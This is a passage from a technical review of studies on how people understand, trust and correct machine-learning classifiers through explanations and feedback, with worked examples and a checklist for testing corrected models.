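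Each of the eight groups of participants saw a different combination of three explanations, or none. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between the groups, and the new measures showed only one. On the first move, people who saw a particular pair of explanations chose squares that were on average 15.4 places below the network's choice, compared with 10.6 for people who saw none. The test across all eight groups gave p = 0.04, but with four moves and more than one measure to test, a single such result could easily be due to chance. Koujalgi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measures are good enough.

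Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, learned more from the method when they applied it to the 69 people who had used the original or redesigned game software. Charts of the losses showed noticeable differences between the two versions on 6 of the 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on only one. The redesign's outdated list of the five best squares explained these differences. The list helped people with three of the six predictions, when the game had continued much as before, and misled them on the other three, when the opponent's move had changed the situation.

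In both versions, women had significantly smaller losses than men, although men's written descriptions of the player had the higher median scores.

Loss in value has limits as a test of understanding. If the network plays well, someone who is good at noughts and crosses can earn partial credit by predicting good moves, without knowing anything about the network. The method also needs a system that assigns a value to each possible output, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers in free text.

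### Proxy tasks and trust ratings

Predicting a system's output is usually a proxy task, a stand-in for the work people will really do with the system. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested how well it stands in for that work, using two online experiments and a smaller think-aloud study. Some participants used explanations to predict what an AI system would decide about the fat content of photographed meals, and others made the decision themselves with the system's help. Results on the prediction task did not forecast results on the decision task. People's ratings of trust and preference did not forecast their performance either, even when they gave those ratings after doing the decision task.

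An explanation can help people predict a system's answer without helping them judge whether it is right. Suppose an explanation lists the ingredients that a system has recognised in a meal, and the system has mistaken yoghurt for cream. From the list, people can easily predict that the system will call the meal fatty. But someone deciding whether the meal is fatty has to notice that the cream is yoghurt, and she may not read the list at all if the system's answer looks reasonable. A clear explanation can also raise her trust in a wrong answer.

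This is a strong argument against using prediction tests to show that an explanation improves decisions. It is weaker against using them to choose people who will correct a model, because those people must predict how the model will respond to a change. But a developer would still need evidence that people who do well on such a test make better corrections. Kulesza and colleagues provided only limited evidence of this in 2015, when they found a weak link between understanding and classifier quality.

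### When users cannot see the errors

People who need a translation often don't know the original language well enough to judge whether the translation is right. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, designed a test for this situation. They recruited 45 people on Prolific with varying knowledge of French. Participants heard short French passages and saw an English translation of each sentence by Whisper, a speech-recognition and translation model from 2022. They also saw a multiple-choice question about the passage, which a small language model, Mistral-7B, answered from the English text. Their only task was to decide which sentences to replace with a professional translation.

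Because a model answered the questions, participants couldn't rely on general knowledge, and a translation error counted only if it led to a wrong answer. A correct answer earned 12 points, reduced in proportion to the share of sentences replaced, so replacing one sentence in four left 9 points. Participants lost 6 points for missing an error that caused a wrong answer. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained such an error.

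The participants' scores can be compared with those of someone who doesn't understand the translator at all. Suppose every passage has four sentences and each of the 11 faulty passages has one damaging error. Accepting every translation would give 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points. Replacing two sentences at random would earn 6 points on each of the five good passages and break even on the others, for a total of 30 points, with about 66% of the questions answered correctly. The real participants averaged 45 points and 67.5%, so they did somewhat better than random choice on points but barely better on accuracy.

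Fluent French speakers averaged 57 points, intermediate speakers 40.5 and people with basic French 38.5. As the game went on, the first two groups got closer to the best possible score, while the basic group moved further from it because they replaced more sentences to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. The grouping may exaggerate the importance of fluency. Han and colleagues started with people's own ratings of their French, then raised or lowered some according to how well those people judged translation quality during the same session. Someone good at spotting bad translations was therefore more likely to count as fluent.

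Some participants also saw a written transcript of the French, and others saw likely errors highlighted in the English. Highlighting produced the most correct answers (70%, against 64.6% with no help) but the lowest average score (38.5 points, against 46.9), because people often replaced whatever was highlighted. They missed fewer errors but rejected more good translations, so the two error rates should be reported separately. The highlighting software had access to a correct English version of the passage, which real users wouldn't have.

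Transcripts gave the highest average score, 49.8 points. Intermediate speakers scored 56.7 with them and 30.0 without, while fluent speakers scored 54.2 with them and 71.0 without. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each of these averages comes from only five or six people, so the drop among fluent speakers in particular may not recur in a larger study.

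Participants learned most quickly to spot errors that came from unclear speech or that left the English incomplete or unnatural. They had the most trouble learning that the translator did worse on sport than on science. In their notes, they most often mentioned stiff, literal translations as a warning sign. That sign doesn't help them catch a sentence that reads smoothly but gives the wrong date.

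## Collecting corrections from people

People can only correct a system in the ways its interface allows. In the gardening example, moving the message to the right folder barely reduced the tilde's influence, because a label doesn't include the reason for the correction. A developer therefore has to decide which kinds of correction to accept, and each kind requires different knowledge.

### Forms of correction

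| Form | Example | What the person has to know | What the correction leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "This belongs in gardening" | The subject | The reason |
| Relevant or irrelevant word | "Ignore the tilde" | Which words have to do with the topic | How much each word should count |
| Weight | "Count 'soil' twice as much" | Roughly how the model combines its features | The reason, and any exceptions |
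| Rule | "Anything about compost is gardening" | The subject, well enough to foresee exceptions | Messages the rule doesn't cover |
| Judgement of a training example | "That old message was in the wrong folder" | What the old message was about | Which part of it misled the model |
| Written instruction | "Don't go by how people sign off" | How to put the fault into words | Exactly how far the instruction extends |

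Marking all twenty of the classifier's items as relevant or irrelevant gives it twenty yes-or-no answers, compared with one for choosing between two folders, but the extra answers are useful only if the person knows the right ones. Adjusting weights requires the most knowledge of the system, because each weight matters only in relation to the others. In the message about soil, the tilde favors cycling by twenty to one and "soil" favors gardening by eight to one. Doubling the odds for "soil" to sixteen to one is sensible, but the classifier still files the message under cycling, now with a probability of 56%.

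People can also judge a proposed correction instead of inventing one. In a 2018 study surveyed by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, a program proposed rewording rules that changed a model's output, and people who knew machine learning or language processing gave feedback on the rules. Most of the 15 studies in the survey collected simpler kinds of feedback. Six collected labels, six collected relevant or irrelevant words, and two of these collected both. Only two let people adjust a word's weight. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention natural-language feedback as an idea for future research.

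### What people wanted to tell an e-mail classifier

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) let people give whatever feedback they liked on a program that sorted e-mails. They gave 13 students with no background in computer science a pen and printed e-mails belonging to an employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into folders for personal mail, résumés, bankruptcy and company news. Each student read 40 sorted messages, then checked the folders the program had predicted for other messages and suggested how to improve the program.

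The students spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation. One showed the rule used to choose a message's folder, another listed words that counted for and against that folder, and the third showed a similar message from the training set. Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand. The list of words that counted against a folder confused people, and no one said anything positive about it.

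Of the students' 331 criticisms and suggestions, 53% concerned which words the program should use, 12% concerned how much a word should count, and 10% concerned reading the text differently, for instance by treating different forms of a word as one. Some suggestions involved more than single words, such as filing a reply with the message it answered. The type of explanation affected what people suggested. Explanations that listed words prompted 69% of the comments about how much a word should count, and explanations that showed similar messages prompted 63% of the comments about combinations of words.

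Stumpf and colleagues also sorted the comments by the kind of knowledge they drew on. They attributed 36% to common sense, such as expecting "qualifications" to appear in mail about résumés, and 30% to knowledge of English. Only 15% relied on knowledge of Enron, such as knowing who ran the company. The remaining 19% were mostly too vague to classify.

The figure for Enron is low partly because the students had no stake in the company and were sorting a stranger's mail. On 22% of the messages, both the students and the program disagreed with the owner, who may have known something they didn't or may have misfiled the message. The figure for English is also less relevant now, because the researchers used that category for knowledge that a program could learn from large collections of text, as language models now do. A developer in 2026 probably has less need for people to point out that "soon"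 is a poor clue to a topic, but still needs the owner to explain how she files her mail.

The students disagreed with the program on 28% of the messages. They were correct on 22% of the messages and mistaken on 6%, so about one objection in five was wrong. After their corrections, 71% to 72% of messages were in the right folder, whichever explanation the students had seen. The program that produced the rules had scored 75% without help, although that figure covers all 122 messages, not just the ones the students checked.

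Some objections were about the explanation rather than the program. One student complained that "points" was the only word highlighted in a pair of similar messages. The program had used all the words, but the explanation highlighted only the most heavily weighted ones that the two messages shared. Deleting "points" from the model would not have fixed the explanation.

In two further experiments, the researchers applied the students' comments about words to a naive Bayes classifier and compared the results with those from their folder corrections alone. Turning the comments into constraints on the classifier's weights reduced accuracy by about 5% for comments on word lists and 3% for comments on similar messages. Some comments were redundant because students often named an obvious word that the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for company news. A second method used each student's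 chosen words as a simple extra classifier, which helped the main one label unsorted mail for further training. With the comments on word lists, this improved accuracy for 11 of the 13 students. With the comments on similar messages, it helped in 7 of 12 cases, and the overall gain was not significant.

### Explainable active learning

Labelling takes time, so developers sometimes use active learning, in which a program selects the examples with the least certain predictions and a person labels only those. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) added explanations to the labelling requests. Their 36 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether people in American census data earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the software retrained it after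 every answer.

Twelve workers saw only the person's details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the five most influential features and a "base chance", which reflected that most people earn less than $80,000. Each worker answered 20 questions from a model that had started with two labelled examples and 20 from one that had learned from about 200.

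The twelve workers who saw explanations wrote 258 comments on them over 480 trials. About 45% of the comments contained too little detail to be useful, often because the worker only expressed agreement. The other 142 break down as follows.

| What the comment asked for or noticed | Comments |
|---|---|
| A feature should count for more or less | 81 |
| Remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect | 28 |
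| Rank or compare several features | 12 |
| Consider how features combine, such as age and education | 10 |
| Confusion about how the features led to the answer | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation from one question to the next | 5 |

People concentrated on what surprised them. The median comment about weights mentioned one feature, and several workers objected to the effects of gender or divorce. Workers who saw a prediction without an explanation mostly wrote about the person's job. The chart therefore drew attention to features people might not have considered, but it also narrowed their focus, as only one participant asked for a feature it did not show.

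The comments about weights usually gave a direction without an amount, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni overstate the evidence when they cite the study as showing that laypeople are bad at correcting weights numerically. The workers had a text box and no way to try out a number. In the 2015 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, novices adjusted weights often when they could see the effect of each change. A developer who can't offer that control can reasonably accept "less" as an answer and find the amount by testing.

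The workers' knowledge of the task changed how explanations affected them. Ghai and colleagues measured this knowledge with 20 practice questions. Adding an explanation to the prediction improved the labels of workers who had scored well on these questions and worsened the labels of those who had scored badly. The low scorers also became more likely to agree with wrong predictions. The researchers had expected explanations to help the less knowledgeable workers most. Each condition had only twelve people, about six high scorers and six low scorers, so the result needs repeating, although it agrees with the earlier result from melanoma diagnosis.

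Explanations made no detectable difference to how much the models improved. The early models gained 12 to 14 percentage points in accuracy from 20 answers, while the later ones hardly changed. By that stage, the workers' labels matched the census only 54% to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Active learning had selected the cases that were hard for the model, and these were hard for people too. Some may have had no reliable answer, since two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes.

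### What giving feedback does to the person

Two experiments from 2020 produced conflicting results on whether giving feedback makes people trust a system more or less. In one, Smith-Renner and colleagues had crowd workers use a naive Bayes text classifier, with or without explanations and with or without a way to correct it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that explanations of a poor model lowered trust and increased frustration, while being able to give feedback restored some trust and reduced the frustration. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but couldn't respond. Some people who could only confirm or change labels found this inadequate.

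*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports the other experiment, which used a simulated face detector. One group only said whether the detector was right about each image. The other also corrected mistakes, by deleting the boxes drawn around supposed faces or adding new ones, and believed the system was learning from this, although the researchers had prepared every output in advance. The people who corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its outputs got better, got worse or stayed the same.

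These two groups differed in the work they did and in what they believed about the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two factors by adding groups and keeping accuracy at 80% throughout. Among the 107 Mechanical Turk workers, believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Those who corrected boxes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse, but neither their trust nor their estimates of its accuracy were significantly lower. According to the abstract, however, feedback lowered both. The analysis reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent repeat of the original experiment.

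The 2026 paper adds two experiments, one with 144 crowd workers and one with 94 computer science students. In both, a naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants reviewed its output for quality control, others corrected its labels, and a third group corrected its labels and chose better words. The last two groups believed the classifier was learning from them. Their feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group thought the classifier had improved during the session, but its accuracy stayed at 80%.

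| | Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2020 | Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text classifier, sometimes poor | Simulated face detector | Text classifier, 80% accurate |
| Explanations | For some participants | None | For everyone |
| People who gave no corrections | Could not respond to the model | Marked each image right or wrong | Reviewed outputs for quality control |
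| Effect of giving corrections | Restored some trust | Lowered trust and perceived accuracy | No significant effect |

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting the box means dwelling on an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them feels more like teaching the system to think as they do. But each passage also had a correct label, and correcting the system's label did not lower trust. The face and text tasks differed in several other ways, including how long each item took. A fairer test would keep the same task and vary only how much room it leaves for opinion.

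Another possibility is that giving feedback has opposing effects, because it offers people a way to fix faults they have already noticed but also makes them spend longer on each one. The chance to fix faults would matter more in Smith-Renner's experiment, where explanations had exposed a poor model, and the extra time would matter more with the face detector, where people could otherwise click "wrong" and move on. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same faulty model, varying who sees explanations and who can correct it, and applying the corrections for only half of those who make them.

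A fall in trust can be appropriate when a model is inaccurate. In the active-learning study, workers who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the later, more accurate one at 2.99. It helps developers when trust rises with accuracy in this way, especially if the same people will decide when the model is ready to use.

### Corrections in natural language

Free-text feedback often leaves out information the system needs. Almost half the comments in the active-learning study contained nothing a developer could act on, and a language model can't recover a reason that the person never gave. Instructions that seem clear can also be ambiguous. "Don't go by how people sign off" might refer only to tildes, or also to names and closing phrases. A program could show the person some other messages that the change would move, so that they can confirm or reject those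 moves. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni similarly recommend letting people check and revise their feedback before it changes the model.

The program should also prompt users to say whom the instruction is for, since many corrections, like the request for a vegan recipe, apply only to the person who makes them. People also need to know whether a correction will last. Some of Smith-Renner's participants expected the classifier to improve after their session even if they had given it no feedback. A chatbot user may likewise assume that one reply has permanently fixed a fault.

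### Setting up the task

Crowd workers need instruction in both the subject and how to make corrections. Ghai and colleagues gave theirs income statistics and revealed the right answer after each practice question. Honeycutt and colleagues required people who would choose words to pass a short test of the highlighting tool. Practice scores can also help a developer decide who should see explanations. People who score badly could label each example before they see the model's answer, which Ghai and colleagues suggest to keep them from simply following it.

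Experts usually need less instruction about the subject and more about the model. A few examples of a correction and its effect on the output might have helped the dermatologists whose corrected concept scores rarely changed the diagnosis. Because experts' time is scarce, a developer should also remove questions that no one could answer from the information given. Active learning may otherwise prioritise them.

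Attention checks show whether people are reading but not whether they know the subject. In the active-learning study, workers had to pick out the profile they had just seen from three, and only one of 37 people failed both times. Honeycutt and colleagues also tested judgment by excluding anyone who correctly assessed fewer than 75% of the right outputs or fewer than 75% of the wrong ones. The separate limits exclude anyone who marks every output as right. In the 2026 paper, this rule removed 9 of 260 crowd workers and 10 of 104 students. The crowd workers had strong records on the platform, which may be why they did better. Repeating a few cases later in the session is a less irritating check for experts, and a second expert can judge a sample.

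Both groups should be able to abstain. Suppose a worker knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and has to guess the rest. She will get about 80 right, but the developer can't tell which answers are guesses. If she can choose "I don't know", the developer gets 60 reliable answers and 40 questions to pass on. A majority vote works less well because it still counts the guesses. Workers should earn the same for abstaining as for answering, or they will have a reason to guess. A few questions with known answers will show whether anyone abstains just to save effort. Separating "I don't know enough about this" from "the message doesn't contain enough information" is also useful, since an expert can help only with the first.

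Finally, the developer should record the reason for each correction, along with the model's output, the version of the model and the explanation the person saw. Without the explanation, no one could later tell that the complaint about "points" concerned the highlighting. Asking people to rate the explanation can also help to identify mistaken corrections. Workers in the active-learning study tended to rate explanations higher when they rejected a correct prediction than when they rejected a wrong one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.10), but rechecking rejected predictions with highly rated explanations takes little effort. Crowd workers can choose from a short list of reasons with space for a comment, while experts can write theirs in full, since there will be few enough for the developer to read.

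## Applying corrections and checking the result

A developer who has collected a correction still has to turn it into a change to the model. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, group such changes by what they alter: the model's parameters, its training data or its training objective. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, such as the probability of a tilde in each folder of the gardening classifier. The objective is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In the simplest case it is the total loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels:

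θ̂ = argmin Σ L(x, y; θ)

The sum covers every input x and label y in the training data D. Training searches a set of allowed values, Θ, for the parameters θ that give the smallest total. A correction can change Θ, D or L.

### Three ways to apply one correction

If someone has marked the tilde as irrelevant, the developer can edit the classifier's parameters so that the tilde has the same probability in both folders. In the message about wet soil, the word "soil" then favors gardening by eight to one, so the classifier gives gardening a probability of 89%. The edit takes effect immediately, but retraining the classifier erases it, so the developer has to repeat it each time. This method also requires a model in which someone can find the parameter to change, and a large neural network has no single parameter for the tilde.

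She can instead edit the data by adding a tilde to 57 of the gardening messages, so that tildes occur 59 times in each folder. After retraining, the tilde favours cycling by only 1.06 to one, and the model assigns the message to gardening with 88% probability. Editing the data works with any kind of model because it doesn't require looking inside the model.

Changing the objective means adding a penalty to the loss:

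L′ = L + λR

R measures the behaviour the developer wants to discourage, and λ sets how much it counts. For features that people have marked as irrelevant, a common choice is

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ aⱼ(xᵢ)²

where mᵢⱼ is 1 if someone marked feature j as irrelevant in example i and 0 otherwise, and aⱼ(xᵢ) is the feature's importance to the model's output on that example.

Without a penalty, a logistic regression might give the tilde a weight of 3 in favour of cycling, or odds of about 20 to one (e³). If the loss rises as (w − 3)² and the penalty is λw², the best weight w is 3/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the weight falls to 1.5 and the odds to 4.5 to one. With λ = 9, the weight falls to 0.3 and the odds to 1.35 to one. Because the developer can try several values of λ, a penalty suits people who think a feature should count for less but can't say how much less.

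The same choice arises with less technical requests. Chen and colleagues give the example of a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with population size. A practitioner could add or remove training examples, penalise models that violate the rule, or search only among models that satisfy it. Chen and colleagues found many such techniques, but researchers had rarely used them with feedback from people outside machine learning.

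In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) tested a penalty on importance scores by training BigBird, a pre-trained language model that is small by 2026 standards, to judge sentiment in film reviews. They simulated a person's feedback with words that annotators had already marked as the reasons for each label. One version of the penalty raised accuracy from 89.1% to 92.3% on product reviews, from 89.0% to 94.4% on restaurant reviews and from 82.0% to 94.0% on a different set of film reviews.

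The results for hate speech were less clear. Lee and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the names of groups, such as "muslims", and tested six versions of the penalty on three collections of messages from other sources. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell in 8, and no version improved it on all three collections. The penalty acts on importance scores, so if these are plausible but don't faithfully describe the network, a distinction Sun makes about explanations, lowering them may not stop the network from using the word.

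### Editing one word at a time

A bad correction can make a model worse even when a developer applies it correctly. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied how people decide which words a model should use and how those decisions affect the model.

In their first study, 100 Mechanical Turk workers each judged whether 56 words were relevant to telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. For each word, they saw ten short extracts from reviews and two scores between 50 and 100, supposedly a model's performance with and without the word. No model existed, and the researchers invented the scores so that they could pair words of every strength with score differences of every size. A worker might read that including "amazing" would lower the score from 94 to 52.

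The researchers fitted this equation to the answers:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 ΔS + 3.464 |P| − 0.621 ΔS |P|

ΔS is the score with the word minus the score without it. |P| is how strongly favourable or unfavourable the word is according to a sentiment dictionary, and it stands for the worker's prior belief about the word.

The coefficients are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the variables. Wu and colleagues normalised both but don't say how. Presumably |P| runs from 0 for a neutral word to 1 for the strongest, and ΔS from −1 to 1, with 0 for no difference. Their second study, which yielded a very similar equation, supports this reading. Its participants removed 28.3 of 56 words on average. If the words are evenly spread in strength and the scores are equal, its equation predicts about 28 removals on this scale, but about 36 if |P| is measured in standard deviations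 from its mean.

On this scale, the first equation gives the following chances that a worker would call a word relevant.

| | Score strongly against the word | No difference in score | Score strongly for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word | 9% | 21% | 44% |
| Strongest word | 85% | 90% | 93% |

Prior belief had a larger effect than the score. The coefficient for |P| is more than three times the one for ΔS, but ΔS covers twice the range, so their effects differ by less than the coefficients do. Going from the worst score to the best adds 2.1 to a neutral word's log-odds, and going from a neutral word to the strongest one adds 3.5 when the scores are equal.

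Workers had good reason to doubt the scores. It is implausible that "amazing" would ruin a classifier of film reviews, and the instructions warned that the scores could be wrong. Workers also took longer when the word and the score conflicted, so a developer could use slow answers to find judgments that need rechecking.

In the second study, 25 people with some training or experience in machine learning edited real models. Each model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on 400 film reviews with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Participants considered the 56 most informative features one at a time and saw the model's F1 score on 100 development reviews with and without each feature. If they rejected a feature, the software removed it and retrained the model before showing the next.

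Mean F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set and fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on a test set of 2,500 reviews. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. That interval is hard to reconcile with their reported mean change of −0.011 and standard deviation of 0.019, which for 25 people would normally give an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003. Whether or not the fall was significant, the edits did not improve the models on new reviews, though anyone who looked only at the development set would have thought they did.

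The practitioners relied mainly on their own view of each word, as the crowd workers had. They rated the importance of the score at 1.96 out of 5, while the crowd workers rated it at 3.24. About 14 of their 28 removals agreed with the score, compared with about 13 expected if they had removed 28 words at random.

### Why local repairs overfit

A model overfits when it suits the examples used to build it better than it suits new ones. People can cause this by choosing edits according to their effect on a small development set. Suppose that none of 56 words affects a model's accuracy on new reviews. Removing any one of them has a 10% chance of correcting the model's prediction for one of 100 development reviews, a 10% chance of making one prediction wrong, and otherwise changes nothing. Someone who keeps only the removals that help will keep 5.6 on average, which will raise the development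 score from 77% to about 83% without improving accuracy on new reviews.

In the practitioners' study, removing one word typically changed the development score by 0.04 to 0.05, or roughly four or five reviews in 100. That is a large effect for one word among thousands, and much of it was probably chance, since a random forest varies slightly from one training run to the next.

Ignoring the score avoids this problem, but people may then remove a word because it contributed to one mistake, without seeing that it prevented many others.

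Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to test whether these results depended on the particular model or on people stopping too soon. The simulated users accepted or rejected changes according to the words' sentiment, the development score, or a mixture of the two based on the practitioners' answers. They deleted words, replaced them with longer phrases, or worked through the model's worst mistakes one document at a time. Each simulation ended once the user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row.

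No decision rule or editing strategy produced a reliable average improvement. The results varied with the data:

- Editing slightly improved models of film reviews but harmed models of Twitter messages and spam.
- Models built from 500 examples improved on average, those built from 1,000 showed no clear change, and those built from 5,000 got worse.
- Very strong regularisation, which forces a model to stay simple, made editing more helpful. But those models were so poor that they still scored badly afterwards.

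The human studies covered only sentiment in film reviews, and people could only keep or drop individual words and short phrases, with no explanation of how the model used them. Only practitioners edited real models, so the study doesn't show what crowd workers' edits would have done. The simulated users took their opinions from a general dictionary, which treats "Oscar" as neutral even though it is high praise in a film review.

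Wu and colleagues also took their test reviews from the same collection as their training reviews. Removing a spurious correlation improves accuracy only on data where the correlation fails, so their study had little chance of detecting that benefit. In the LIME experiment, where crowd workers' deletions helped, the test pages came from a different source than the training pages.

### When labels are scarce

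The simulations suggest that editing features helps most when a model has few examples to learn from. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones tested the most favourable case with an oracle, a program that used every document's label to rank words by how informative they were. A support vector machine then learned from only 7 or 22 labelled documents, using either every word or just the oracle's top-ranked words. They ran this test on 42 text-classification problems from three collections.

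| Average F1 | 7 documents, all words | 7 documents, oracle's words | 22 documents, all words | 22 documents, oracle's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.345 | 0.446 | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.290 |
| Broadcast and wire news | 0.186 | 0.290 | 0.282 | 0.407 |

With seven documents, many words separate the categories by accident, and the classifier cannot identify which ones will keep doing so. The oracle's list removes most of the accidental ones. Selecting words automatically from the few labelled documents helped little or not at all, because those documents contain too little information. The scores in the table are optimistic, since the researchers also chose the number of words that gave the best F1 on each problem.

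Raghavan and colleagues then asked eight people, most of them computer science students, to pick out the informative words from a mixture of informative and uninformative ones. People found 65% of the oracle's top 20 words, and 58% of the words they chose were on its list. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 38% and 35%. People took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document, about five times as long. The researchers also report that a method combining both kinds of judgment learned faster than one using document labels alone.

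In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested this with 43 people who had no background in machine learning. Each had 12 minutes to read 24 newsgroup messages on computers, items for sale, medicine and space, and to highlight anything that would help a program recognise the topic. They highlighted an average of 32 features each. About 40% of these were new to the classifiers, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or "for sale" combined with a dollar sign.

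The most successful of the ordinary classifiers was naive Bayes with a simple adjustment. The gardening classifier adds one to every count, while this method adds more than one to a word's count in the topic a person has linked it with. When an oracle supplied ten words per topic, the method's F1 on these newsgroups rose from 0.643 to 0.817. Real users' words also improved it significantly, but by less. Across the methods, the gap between users and oracle reached 10 percentage points.

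How the developer applied the words mattered even more for methods that also learned from unlabelled messages. A support vector machine of this type did worse with users' words than an ordinary one that ignored them, although the oracle's words had improved it considerably. Another method used only the users' words as guidance and did worst of all. Testing a method only with an oracle's ideal feedback can therefore miss that it fails with feedback from real users.

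The oracle may also have had an unfair advantage. Its top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. The word probably comes from the line that introduces a quotation in a reply, so it may distinguish these four newsgroups without having anything to do with medicine. The test messages came from the same newsgroups, so such words helped the oracle, and users got no credit for leaving them out.

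Das and colleagues' results differ from Wu and colleagues', but the two are compatible because Das and colleagues' participants added knowledge to a classifier that had only six messages per topic to learn from, while Wu and colleagues' practitioners could only remove words from models trained on 400 reviews. Wu and colleagues suggest that once a model has enough labels, people's time may be better spent labelling more examples. This fits the success of the label-only group in the explanatory-debugging experiment.

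### Counting the same evidence twice

Showing people what a model has learned can also cause overfitting. If they repeat the model's conclusion and the developer treats their answer as new evidence, the model's confidence rises without any new information. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this by estimating what a person knew before seeing the model's conclusion.

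Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that a word is relevant, or odds of four to one. A person sees this and also answers 0.8. If the developer counts her answer as independent evidence, the odds become sixteen to one and the probability rises to 0.94. Daee and colleagues instead assume that her answer already combines the model's evidence with her own, so they divide her odds by the model's:

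her own evidence = (her odds) / (model's odds)

Dividing her odds of four to one by the model's odds of four to one gives one, so her answer adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.8. If she had answered 0.9, which is odds of nine to one, her own evidence would be 2.25 to one. Multiplying the model's odds by 2.25 gives nine to one, which matches her answer.

Forty-eight students and researchers took part in a test of the method, and the analysis covered 45 of them. The model predicted star ratings from the text of kitchen-product reviews and was trained on only 500 reviews. Participants used sliders to indicate how likely each of 70 words was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's estimate for each word for the other 22.

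The model's mean squared error on new reviews (the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings) was 1.835 without feedback. It fell to 1.749 with answers from people whose sliders started at zero, and to 1.744 with answers from people who saw the estimates. Correcting the second group's answers reduced it to 1.705 and lowered the error for all 22 people.

The estimates had influenced people's ratings. For example, the model wrongly gave "recommend" a probability of only 0.16, and people who saw this rated the word 0.74 on average, compared with 0.84 for those who didn't. But the correction assumes that people combine evidence exactly as probability theory requires, and 10 of the 22 said they had not paid much attention to the estimates. For them, the method subtracts evidence they may never have used, so it is unclear why their predictions improved too. Applying the same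 correction to the group who never saw the estimates would help show whether it works for the reason Daee and colleagues give.

### Words that look wrong but predict well

People who delete every feature that looks wrong will sometimes delete a useful one. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked for such features in classifiers of Amazon reviews. Each classifier was a logistic regression trained on 200,000 reviews of one type of product, so its odd-looking words were unlikely to be due to a small sample.

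The word "problems" predicts a favourable review because customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicts an unfavourable review of a car part because customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

The researchers showed 300 Prolific workers only words whose removal significantly reduced a classifier's performance. Workers without help guessed the direction of the prediction correctly half the time, no better than chance. Only 25% of their answers both gave the right direction and accepted the word as strong evidence.

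Other workers could see what share of the reviews containing the word were favourable. This improved their answers, but they didn't find it any more understandable or trustworthy than having no help. People did best when they also saw example reviews or common phrases containing the word. Even then, they were no more confident in their answers, so a developer can't use confidence to tell who has understood.

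A developer can also predict which words will cause trouble. Qu and colleagues used a language model, BART, to predict which sentiment each of 600 words suggested, and the predictions closely matched people's intuitions (a correlation of 0.91). If a classifier uses a word in a way that contradicts BART's prediction, the developer could show users examples of the word before offering a button to delete it.

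Removing a predictive word can still be right. "Problems" is useful because of how people write about products, so it will probably still be useful for next year's reviews, whereas the tilde is useful only because of one cyclist. Other correlations are real but shouldn't be used for the decision. Qu and colleagues mention earlier research in which pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. If they survived because doctors treated them more intensively, a hospital that used a model with this correlation to decide who needs treatment could endanger patients with asthma. Similarly, a developer may decide that the name of a religious group should never count as evidence of hate speech, even if the model becomes less accurate. Test scores aren't enough to make that decision, because it depends on how the model should behave.

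### Checking a corrected model

The following procedure would catch most of the failures described here.

1. Set aside a test set before anyone sees the model's output, and use a separate development set for feedback. As Daee and colleagues point out, a validation set that people respond to effectively becomes more training data. The same happens to a test set if the developer consults it after every round of edits.

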